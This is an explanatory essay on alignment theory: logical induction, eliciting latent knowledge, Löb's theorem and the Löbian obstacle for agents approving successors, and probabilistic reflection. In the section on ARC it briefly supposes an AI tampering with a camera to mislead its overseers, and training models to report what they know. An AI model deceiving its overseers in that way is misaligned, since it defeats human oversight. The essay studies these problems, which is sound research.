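# How long-stuck problems in AI alignment theory came to move: the Löbian obstacle, logical induction and eliciting latent knowledge

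## What counts as a stuck problem, and the logic needed to follow the cases

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what their designers and users intend. In the theoretical part of this work, researchers take a difficulty that a future system might have, simplify it until they can state it precisely, and look for a method that overcomes it or a proof that no method can. For years, researchers tried to solve several such problems directly without success. They eventually made progress on these problems, but only some of it came from finding the answer.

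In the second half of 2014 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked his local study group to find an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has had time to compute, a target he called the Benford test. By his account in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, the group worked on it for about six months and everything it tried failed. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that passed, though he thought it "really hacky and ugly", and eleven months later he had the idea behind a much more general result. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked how to train an AI model to report what it knows, including facts its human overseers cannot see. They saw little reason to think they were stuck, and hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be well on the way to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what made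 it so difficult. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), now works on a different question, which is how to learn more about a neural network's outputs than random sampling reveals. Although they had been more hopeful than Garrabrant's group, they did not get a solution, and it is harder to say whether they got as far as they had hoped in understanding the difficulty.

### Stalls and how they end

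Call a period like Garrabrant's six months a stall: people work on a stated problem and no proposal survives. The word "stated" matters. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, remark of their own subject, a major obstacle was that nobody could say what a satisfactory solution would look like. Researchers in that position may be confused, but they have no fixed demand that proposals keep failing to meet. A stall can end in four ways:

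- The problem is solved: someone meets the original demand. Garrabrant's first algorithm passed the Benford test.
- The problem is weakened: someone meets a lesser demand. The classical standard for rational belief rules out every betting strategy that would guarantee a profit at the believer's expense, whereas logical induction rules out only unlimited profits by strategies that a computer can work out efficiently.
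- The problem is replaced: people take up a different question. ARC went from training models to answer honestly to formalising explanations of what networks do, the task it described in *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, and then to beating random sampling.
- The problem is abandoned: work stops. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the other main organisation in these histories, parted with its theory team in June 2024.

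Each label applies to a particular problem and particular people, so one piece of work can have two labels. Garrabrant solved the Benford test, but the wider problem behind it has what he and his co-authors call a partial solution. The label "abandoned" needs the most care. MIRI (2024) announced that the departing researchers, including Garrabrant, would continue independently, and the field review *Theory* still lists tiling agents (agents that can approve successors built on their own pattern) as an active line of work with four papers. Replacement can also be partial, since ARC still refers readers to the 2021 report for an account of its broader agenda.

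### Two organisations that began with theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up MIRI in 2000, at first to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He later decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 he had turned the institute towards alignment. From 2013 its main work was "agent foundations", the basic theory of how an ideal agent should reason and decide.

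Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gave the institute's reasons for starting work before the systems existed. They wanted problems that bore on alignment in particular, that people could make progress on immediately, that ordinary AI research would not solve in passing, and that nobody could safely hand to a machine. They used chess as a precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move does not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfectly in principle, by searching the whole tree of possible moves. Nate Soares tells the same story in *MIRI's Approach* and adds that it took another forty-six years for a practical program to beat the world champion. That program never searched the full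 tree, but it depended on Shannon's concepts.

Soares also says that MIRI found its problems by asking what we still could not solve if the task were far simpler. In his example, a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants only to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. He argued that nobody knew what program to write. The program would need a model of the world in which it could find the carbon atoms, and it would have to keep finding them after it learned that atoms have parts.

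The chess story shows that theory can be useful even when it comes decades before its application. It is weaker support for the claim that theory has to come first. Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often preceded theory, and they limit the claim to settings where mistakes can kill people.

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, according to Longterm Wiki. He was already familiar with MIRI's questions, and Soares and Fallenstein discuss his 2014 proposal for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. But ARC focused on neural networks trained by roughly the methods already in use. It expected these networks to become severely misaligned if developers scaled them up far enough, and it wanted alignment methods ready before that happened.

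The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues for working on paper partly because it is faster. Its researchers reject an algorithm if they can tell any plausible story in which it eventually fails, so they can discard most ideas without building anything. Christiano and colleagues also insist on the worst case because they wanted a training method that would work whatever the facts turned out to be. A developer who fears that an AI might tamper with a camera can install more cameras, but whether that works depends on how clever the AI is. ARC acknowledges that by focusing on the worst case, researchers may miss methods that exploit some helpful structure in real networks.

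The two organisations have since moved in opposite directions. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy were now its top priority, as it had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. Christiano, returning to lead ARC, argued in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that theory was still worth doing even with powerful systems already in use. He estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, he argued, people may have only months or years to find something else in the middle of a crisis, so some of the thinking should happen beforehand. He called the work a gamble and gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

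| Date | Problem | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Trust in successors | The writer Vernor Vinge stresses how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves |
| 2013 | Trust in successors | Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff apply Vinge's point to agents that build other agents, and describe the Löbian obstacle: an agent that relies on proofs cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does |
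| Late 2014 | Logical uncertainty | Garrabrant proposes the Benford test; about six months of failure follow |
| 23 December 2014 | Both of the above | MIRI announces its agenda in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014); Soares and Fallenstein list both problems as open |
| March 2015 | Logical uncertainty | A first algorithm passes the Benford test |
| February 2016 | Logical uncertainty | Garrabrant finds the central idea of logical induction; the paper follows that year |
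| 2020 to 2025 | Debate between AIs | Researchers struggle with long arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate |
| December 2021 | Eliciting latent knowledge | Christiano and colleagues publish their report and hope for significant progress within a year |
| June 2024 | Agent foundations | MIRI parts with its theory team |
| 2026 | Explaining neural networks | Christiano returns to ARC as executive director |

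### Proof, and what a theory can prove about itself

The Löbian obstacle is named after Löb's theorem, published in 1955, which builds on work Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Understanding either one requires an exact idea of what a proof is.

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones, both precise enough that a machine could check any purported proof line by line. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists its axioms, which write the number after x as x′, so that 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0″. Two of them govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′. These two are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. The second axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, and the first gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Replacing 0′ + 0 with 0′ inside the brackets gives 0″.

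That proof is a string of symbols, and Gödel saw that one can give every such string a code number. A mechanical computation can then check whether the number n codes a correct proof of the sentence with number m. PA can express all such computations, so it contains a sentence that is true exactly when some number codes a proof of 1 + 1 = 2. Logicians write this sentence as □(1 + 1 = 2) and read the box as "it is provable that". PA proves this sentence too, since the proof above has a code number and PA can verify the computation that checks it. In the same way, whenever PA proves a sentence A, it also proves □A.

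A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Since a contradiction would let PA prove anything at all, it is enough to ask whether PA proves 0 = 1. "PA is consistent" thus becomes a sentence of arithmetic, ¬□(0 = 1), where ¬ means "not". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove this sentence. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the argument, which in outline has four steps:

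1. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which PA proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G. In effect, G says "G is not provable".
2. Suppose PA proved G. Then it would prove □G, as it does for every theorem. By step 1 it would also prove ¬□G. That is a contradiction, so if PA is consistent it does not prove G.
3. The reasoning in step 2 is elementary enough to carry out inside PA. So PA proves the sentence "if ¬□(0 = 1), then ¬□G".
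4. Now suppose PA proved its own consistency, ¬□(0 = 1). By step 3 it would prove ¬□G, and by step 1 it would then prove G. But step 2 showed that a consistent PA never proves G.

Most of the work is in step 3, where fully verifying one ingredient takes about a dozen pages. The argument holds for any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic, not just PA.

The theorem concerns what one particular theory can derive. It does not make the consistency of PA unknowable, though people often take it to mean more than it does. PA with ¬□(0 = 1) added as an axiom proves in a single line that PA is consistent. This enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency, and adding another axiom to assert that consistency produces a theory with the same limitation. A theory's proof of its own consistency would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including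 the one that says it is consistent.

The gap matters in practice for an agent that acts only on what it can prove. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent to be able to reason that its successor thinks as it does, that its own thinking is sound, and that the successor's thinking is therefore sound. But a consistent formal theory cannot prove the middle step, that its own reasoning is sound.

### Uncertainty about what the axioms already settle

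Proofs also take time to find, and an agent often has to act before it has one. Standard probability theory, the obvious tool for acting without a proof, deals with a different kind of ignorance. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with a closed box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is inside can assign probabilities to the candidates. The theory does not help someone who has the complete blueprint but has not had time to trace what the machine does, because it assumes that anyone who knows the blueprint also knows where the ball comes out. This second kind of ignorance, about statements whose truth is already settled but not yet computed, is called logical uncertainty.

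The assumption comes from a rule that seems harmless: if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues apply it to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, applying the rule to its negation means the claim must have probability 0. This rules out any probability between 0 and 1, including the 10 per cent or so that most people would give without looking up the digit.

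The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950. An obvious repair is to apply the rule only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This removes the absurdity but leaves open what the probability should be before then, and finding a principled answer is hard. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences with many of the properties people wanted. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in the same year that no algorithm could even approximate it.

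### The surviving evidence

The histories of these problems are based on dated research posts and reports, papers, and a few first-person recollections. A dated forecast, such as the one Christiano and colleagues made in December 2021, is valuable because the forecasters did not yet know the outcome. Papers show what someone had proved by a certain time, but usually include much less about how they found the proof.

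Recollections fill some of that gap, but people tend to remember events as neater than they were. Garrabrant's account is unusually frank. He admits that he cannot remember when he came up with each part of an early proposal, and he corrected the date of the central discovery after a commenter queried it. Even so, another reader remarked that the account doesn't seem to explain how he reached the decisive idea of treating probabilities as prices in a market. These accounts also exist because somebody thought the episode worth recording, and there are far fewer records of problems that people dropped without comment.

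## The Löbian obstacle: why a proof-based agent could not trust a successor like itself

An AI system that can rewrite its own program or build a successor should first have good reason to expect the new version to pursue the same goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned this requirement into a logic problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They described an agent that acts only on proofs and asked whether it could approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft, they refined the work at MIRI workshops in November 2012, where Christiano took part, and April 2013.

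### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent has a formal theory T, a goal G and a list of possible actions. T includes PA and a description of the agent's surroundings. For each action b, the agent searches for a proof in T of b → G, meaning "if I do b, then G". It does b only if it finds such a proof. If it finds no proof for any action, it does nothing, which is harmless by assumption. Any action with a proof will do, so the agent does not look for the best one.

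One action available to the agent is to build a successor with the same theory, goal and rule. Approving that successor ought to be easy, because the agent already follows that rule.

The parent cannot decide whether to trust its successor by predicting the successor's actions. A successor worth building is faster or cleverer than its parent, and an agent that could predict a smarter agent's actions in detail would already be as smart. Fallenstein and Soares called this the Vingean principle in a 2015 survey, whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They used the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about one's own future versions under this limit. People reason about machines in a similar way. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, but they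 knew how it searched through possible games, so they had reason to expect it to play to win.

For the toy agent, the principle means that the parent may prove things about every action the successor might take, but may not work through the particular action it will take. Let b now mean "the successor does b". The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor's program lets it do b only after it has found a proof of b → G. So, for every action b, b → □(b → G).
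2. Suppose the successor does some action b. Then □(b → G).
3. If T proves b → G, then b → G is true. In symbols, □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. The successor did b, so G.

Every step is routine except step 3. If the parent knew which action the successor would take, it could look for the proof of b → G itself and skip step 3. But it has to approve the successor before seeing any of its proofs, so T must prove "if T proves X, then X" for sentences X that T may not have proved.

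### Löb's theorem and the missing step

Löb's theorem says that, for any formal theory T with enough arithmetic and any sentence X,

**if T proves □X → X, then T proves X.**

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because anyone with proofs of A → B and of A can join them into a proof of B.
- T proves □A → □□A, because T can verify for itself that it can check its own proofs.

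It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel's method supplies one for which T proves that L is equivalent to □L → X. In words, L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then X". Now suppose that T proves □X → X. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → X), by the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → X), by putting a box around line 1 and distributing it.
3. □L → (□□L → □X), by distributing the box again.
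4. □L → □X, because □L already gives □□L.
5. □L → X, from line 4 and the assumption that □X → X.
6. L, because line 5 is exactly what L amounts to.
7. □L, because T has just proved L.
8. X, from lines 5 and 7.

Gödel's second theorem is the case where X is 0 = 1, since □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 expresses the consistency of T. A version of the same limit applies to programming languages. *Löb’s Theorem*, an anonymous preprint with several variants of the proof written in the proof assistant Agda, points out that if the theorem holds for a language in which every program halts, nobody can write an interpreter for that language in itself.

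Suppose T did prove step 3 for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove b → G for every action b, including "dismantle the power station", whatever G is, and the agent would have permission to do anything. If T proves step 3 only for actions it can already prove good, the step doesn't let the agent approve anything new. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, and because of it, as MIRI put it when summarising later work, the agent fails to justify even obviously safe rewrites. For example, it could not approve an exact copy of itself on a faster computer.

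Loosening the test does not help either, because it makes every action acceptable. The looser test counts an action as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. The hope is that every chain of approvals must eventually end in a proof of safety. But under this definition, T proves that any provably acceptable action is acceptable, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action is acceptable.

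### Ten generations of trust

One theory trusts another if it proves, for every sentence X, "if the other theory proves X, then X". Although a theory cannot trust itself in this sense, a stronger theory can trust a weaker one. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves X, then X" for every sentence X, let T₂ be T₁ plus the corresponding axioms about T₁, and so on.

An agent that uses T₁₀ can carry out step 3 for a successor that uses T₉, which can then approve one that uses T₈, and so on. The tenth successor uses T₀, which trusts no theory on the list, so it cannot approve a successor. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ only delays this. One can also build a theory that trusts every Tₙ at once, but an agent using it must give its successor some particular Tₙ, which allows only n more successors after that. Logicians can extend such lists past the finite numbers using ordinals, but every descending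 sequence of ordinals also stops after finitely many steps.

The agents also lose mathematical ability as they step down to weaker theories. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones by a fixed rule, and the player provably always wins in the end. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights at once, while T₁ can prove it for all heights. So an agent that steps down from T₁ to T₀ to "improve" itself can no longer prove this theorem.

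### Chains of theories without end

One could instead reverse the countdown, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on without end. Each theory would consist of PA plus trust in the next theory, which has not yet been defined. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof, mostly Will Sawin's, that exactly one sequence of theories fits this seemingly circular definition.

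Unfortunately, all the theories in that sequence are inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proved that every Tₙ is inconsistent. Each Tₙ includes PA, so it would prove that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But each Tₙ also trusts Tₙ₊₁, and so proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Every Tₙ would therefore be inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that every Tₙ is inconsistent, then every Tₙ is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that every Tₙ is inconsistent, and what PA proves about arithmetic is true.

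The argument only works if PA can prove, for all n at once, that each theory trusts the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked it by having Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ provided that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. PA can check this condition for any particular n by decoding the number. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent, and ZFC is much stronger than PA. The resulting theories are consistent but unsound, which means that they prove some false sentences. For instance, T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, and hence that ZFC contains a contradiction.

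At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Christiano found a sequence without this defect. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* keeps the condition about ZFC but weakens the theories. Tₙ is PA plus the single axiom that if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. These theories are sound if ZFC is consistent.

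To prove this, suppose ZFC were inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ would then add nothing, so Tₙ would be no stronger than PA. Each earlier theory, back to T₀, would be PA plus the statement that the next theory is consistent, so all of them would be consistent. This reasoning can be carried out in ZFC, so ZFC proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. Now suppose T₀ really were inconsistent. ZFC would prove that it was, and so would prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem would make ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. T₁ must then also be consistent, because T₀ proves that it is, and if it were not, T₀ would prove that as well. The same argument applies to each later theory in turn.

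A consistent theory can still prove false things, but consistency is enough for an agent when the goal is for something to hold at every moment and a computer could check each moment separately. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world". If the world were going to end at time t, PA could in principle prove it by computing what happens up to t. A successor's theory that proved the world safe at time t would then be inconsistent. A parent that knows the theory is consistent can therefore believe what it proves about safety.

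The agents in this chain still lose something with each generation, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ does not. But the loss is small when measured by the ordinals logicians use to compare the strength of theories. A sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so all the theories beyond some point in the chain have the same ordinal.

Goals such as "cure the disease eventually" are still out of reach. If a theory falsely proves that a cure will come, the lack of a cure on any particular day doesn't refute it, because the cure might still come later. No one can extend Fallenstein's result to every kind of goal, either. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, …", where a computer can check the rest. "Someone presses the button and it then stays down for ever" has this form. *Descending sequences in reflection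 hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the theorem that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories, each of which proves the next one 2-consistent. An agent that wants an endless chain of sound successors has to accept some limit on what it can trust them to achieve.

### The agent that always puts it off

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied agents that are part of their own environment, as are their future versions. In their logical model, the naive approaches either ran into the Löbian obstacle or led to what they called the procrastination paradox.

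Suppose an agent must press a button at least once, on any day. On Monday it considers leaving the job to Tuesday's version of itself, which will act only if it has proved that its action leads to someone pressing the button. Monday's agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed whatever Tuesday's version does, and it doesn't press it. Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on, so the button is never pressed even though every version has a proof that it will be.

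This is why the false theorems in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain are a practical problem. The paradox shows that the same excess of trust can give an agent a false belief about its own task, whereas a mistaken belief about set theory alone might do little harm. Fallenstein's theories avoid the paradox because they do not guarantee that "someone will press the button" is true whenever a successor proves it.

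### An unknown number instead of a countdown

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a repair, called parametric polymorphism, in which parent and successor use the same theory. They added a symbol κ to T, standing for a whole number that T does not specify. Under a new axiom, if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves X, then X is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

The theory now partly trusts itself and is still consistent. If κ is 0, the axiom does not apply, so it is trivially true. If κ is 1, the axiom requires that whatever the theory proves holds when κ is 0, and it does, because the theory is true in that case. The same reasoning extends to 2, 3 and so on, so κ can be as large as we like.

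The agent then asks whether an action keeps things safe for the next κ steps. When its successor proves this about an action, the parent can conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. That is enough, because the parent has already used one step to build the successor. According to the discussion in *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, no agent, however far down the line, discovers that κ has run out, because no agent learns anything about κ, and every agent can approve the next.

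It is hard to say what such an agent believes. We can see from the outside that κ may be any number, so the agent is safe for as long as we like. The agent can't see this. It cares about the next κ steps, and its theory doesn't specify what κ measures.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, 2015) uses HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Its example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. The simple way to keep it safe is to require a proof that each update won't overwrite the file before the next replacement, and to check that the update leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged. The designers then need to establish only once that they can believe what the proof checker accepts. But this prevents any update from improving the checker. To allow such improvements,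 the system must trust proofs about versions that will themselves trust proofs about later versions, and so on.

Fallenstein and Kumar started from a formal copy of HOL inside HOL. Kumar and others had already proved that whatever the inner copy proves is true in every model, meaning every interpretation that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar then built a model in which the inner sentences mean the same as the outer ones, so if the inner copy proves X, then X. Gödel's theorem rules out proving this in HOL alone, so they also assumed that there is a "strongly inaccessible" set, one too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations.

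The inner proofs cannot use that assumption. To trust proofs that assume n nested inaccessible sets, the outer system has to assume n + 1 of them, which is the countdown from T₁₀ again. Fallenstein and Kumar avoided this by using a variable, a technique they called model polymorphism. The system accepts an update only with a proof that, for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible sets, the update is safe for t further replacements. Trusting the proof takes one more set, but installing the update uses up one replacement, so the two cancel and the new version can apply the same test to its own successor. The system still has to assume that t nested inaccessible sets exist for every t. This follows from the existence of a still larger set, called a Mahlo cardinal, which set theorists assume fairly often.

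The automation took about 1,800 lines of code and another 1,000 lines of proof script. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein wrote it because people who work only on the theory may misjudge where the engineering difficulties are. The work did reveal difficulties that the theory had not made obvious, most importantly with HOL's type system. One definition in HOL can apply to many types of object, and the translation has to distinguish all the versions. Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying system for later, and MIRI named toy agents inside HOL as the next goal.

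Fallenstein and Kumar discuss an existing theorem prover, Milawa, that lets users replace its entire proof checker if they first prove that the new one accepts only what the old one could have proved. The new checker can be faster, but it cannot prove anything the old one couldn't. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped their approach would also allow a new checker to prove more than the old one, as long as everything it proved was true.

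### Whether proofs are the right model

The obvious objection is that real AI systems do not act on proofs. Mathematicians rely on colleagues' theorems without reading the proofs, and manage despite occasional errors. An agent might likewise rely on its successor's conclusions by assigning them a high probability, and Löb's theorem does not directly apply to probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that Stuart Armstrong pointed this out in 2013 but did not show that such agents can tile.

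Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. But they considered proof the best formal model then available of reasoning about a successor in the abstract, and hoped that what they learned would carry over to more realistic agents. The usual alternative, in which an agent calculates the expected value of each option, violates the Vingean principle because it assumes the agent can think through every consequence, including everything its smarter successor will do.

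I think this reply is right but incomplete. The toy model does isolate a real question, which is how an agent can rely on reasoning it has not seen. A long chain of approvals is also a reason to want something close to proof. If each approval has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in a million approvals is about 63 per cent. But the reply does not establish that the Löbian obstacle itself, as opposed to the general question, has any counterpart for agents that do not use proofs. If it has none, the repairs described above only fix a fault in the model.

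Outsiders had doubts about the research programme as a whole. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It later explained that it had not recommended more because it was unconvinced of the value of MIRI's approach compared with other work on AI safety. It had also found the technical quality of the results hard to judge.

### What had moved by 2015

Löb's theorem rules out the original aim, which was for an agent to trust its own theory without restriction. By 2015, researchers had weakened the problem and could construct endless chains of successors for goals of the "never let this happen" kind, using sound theories and assumptions that many set theorists would accept. They had no comparable result for goals of the "make this happen eventually" kind, and the procrastination paradox gave them reason to be wary of any proposal that seemed to provide one.

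Researchers made progress by identifying exactly which part of the requirement caused the trouble and weakening it slightly. Fallenstein asked for consistency instead of the full trust that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for, and the false theorems disappeared. This was possible because the problem was precise enough that a few lines of logic could show that a bad idea failed. The case also supports building things early, since the HOL work exposed difficulties that two years of theory had missed.

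It gives much less encouragement to stay within the first formalism. Each repair made the agent's theory more peculiar by adding a condition about contradictions in set theory, a number the agent can never learn, or a tower of enormous sets. None of these has anything to do with why one would trust a successor. They were needed because the agent may act only on proof, which the model's authors thought was its least realistic feature. By 2013 some of the same people were already trying to relax that requirement by letting a theory assign probabilities to its own sentences.

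## Fixed points as a way around self-reference: probabilistic truth and reflective oracles

An agent that wants to trust everything its successor might prove could say so in one sentence, "whatever my successor proves is true", if it had a word for truth. But in 1936 Alfred Tarski showed that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, Gödel's method would produce a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not true.

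Logicians had two standard replies. One uses a tower of languages, each defining truth for the language below, but an agent that works its way down the tower eventually reaches the bottom. The other lets some sentences be neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes the objection that such a language provides no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many harmless self-referential statements end up undefined along with the paradoxical ones.

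The draft, by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, took a third approach. They argued that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate but can contain a symbol for the probabilities a reasoner assigns to its sentences. Philosophers had already tried something similar. *On the Probabilistic Convention T* (2008) showed that one can consistently assign the same probability to a sentence and to the claim that it is true, if the usual addition rule for probabilities only has to hold for finitely many alternatives at a time.

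### Certainty within any margin

Let P(φ) be the probability that the reasoner assigns to the sentence φ, and let Pr be the symbol for those probabilities in the reasoner's own language. P must be coherent, meaning that the possible interpretations of the language can be weighted so that P(φ) is the total weight of those in which φ is true. Theorems then get probability 1 and contradictions get 0.

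Ideally, Pr would describe P exactly, meaning that for all fractions a and b, P(φ) would lie between a and b if and only if the reasoner was certain that Pr(φ) did. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows why this fails, using a sentence H that is equivalent to "Pr(H) < 1". If P(H) is below 1, the reasoner is certain that Pr(H) < 1 and therefore certain of H, so P(H) is 1. But if P(H) is 1, the reasoner is certain that Pr(H) < 1, so P(H) must be below 1.

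Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction of the requirement:

**if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.**

The reasoner is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but need not be certain of their exact values.

Suppose a sentence G is equivalent to "my probability is below one half", or Pr(G) < ½. If P(G) were less than ½, the reasoner would be certain that Pr(G) < ½ and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were more than ½, the reasoner would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly ½, which causes no contradiction. The reasoner is certain that Pr(G) lies within any given range around ½, such as 0.499 to 0.501, but it does not know whether Pr(G) is below ½. It assigns probability ½ to Pr(G) being below ½ by an amount smaller than any positive fraction.

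This depends on leaving out the endpoints of the range. If the rule also covered ranges that include their endpoints, such as "at least ½ and at most 0.6", a reasoner with P(G) equal to ½ would be certain that Pr(G) was at least ½, and so certain that G was false. The contradiction would return.

### Why a consistent assignment exists

Satisfying the rule for one sentence is easy, but P has to satisfy it for every sentence at once, including sentences that refer to each other's probabilities. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. If a function maps numbers from 0 to 1 to numbers in the same range and its graph has no jumps, it must have a fixed point, because the graph has to meet the diagonal line where output equals input.

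The liar sentence produces a graph with a jump. Suppose the reasoner believes that its probability for G is x. If x is below ½, it should assign G probability 1, and if x is above ½, it should assign 0. The graph therefore drops from 1 to 0 at x = ½, skipping over the diagonal. But at x = ½, the weakened rule allows any probability from 0 to 1, which fills in the drop with a vertical line that meets the diagonal at ½.

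Shizuo Kakutani's theorem extends this picture to functions that return a set of permitted outputs instead of a single one. Here the input is an entire assignment of probabilities, P′. The output is the set of coherent assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form "P′(φ) lies between a and b", with Pr standing for P′. The theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own output set if three main conditions hold:

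- Every output set contains something. One can always interpret the symbol Pr as P′ itself.
- A mixture of two permitted assignments is also permitted. If both are certain of a statement, so is any average of them.
- The graph has no missing edge. If a series of inputs approaches a limit, and permitted outputs for them approach a limit too, the second limit must be a permitted output for the first.

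The last condition holds because the ranges are open. If the limiting input puts φ's probability strictly between a and b, the inputs in the series eventually put it there too. Their outputs then assign probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is in that range, and so does the limit of those outputs. If the range included its endpoints, the inputs' probabilities for φ could approach an endpoint from outside without ever entering the range.

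An assignment satisfies the reflection rule if it belongs to its own output set. According to the walkthrough, the draft concludes that Tarski's limit is partly an artefact of demanding infinite precision.

### Why this did not give an agent trust in its successors

The theorem shows that a suitable P exists, but no program can compute it. Such a program would give every theorem of arithmetic a probability above ½ and every refutable sentence a probability below ½. It would therefore separate the two groups, which no program can do.

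More basically, an agent that means to rely on a successor with the same P must believe that P is reliable in general, and it cannot do so under the weakened rule. That rule requires P(H) to be 1 for the earlier sentence H, "my probability is below 1", so the reasoner is certain that Pr(H) < 1. It is wrong, though only by an infinitesimal amount. If it also believed that the reflection rule held for its own probabilities, it could infer from Pr(H) < 1 that it was certain of "Pr(H) < 1". That sentence is H, so Pr(H) would be 1, a contradiction. The reasoner must therefore give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and obeys the rule.

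*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* came out of an attempt to get around this by having a reasoner start with a small probability that it was reflective and raise it by repeated updating. The attempt failed because a reflective reasoner cannot assign a positive probability to being reflective in the first place. One can construct a reasoner that is certain it obeys the rule, but then the rule does not hold for it.

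The problem of the agent that keeps leaving the button for tomorrow's version of itself to press also came back. In May 2014 MIRI drew attention to a short technical report by Fallenstein, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*. As Fallenstein and Soares describe the finding, the probabilistic system fails in almost the same way as the proof-based systems. So the change from proofs to probabilities had weakened Tarski's barrier but had not removed the difficulty that led MIRI to try probabilities.

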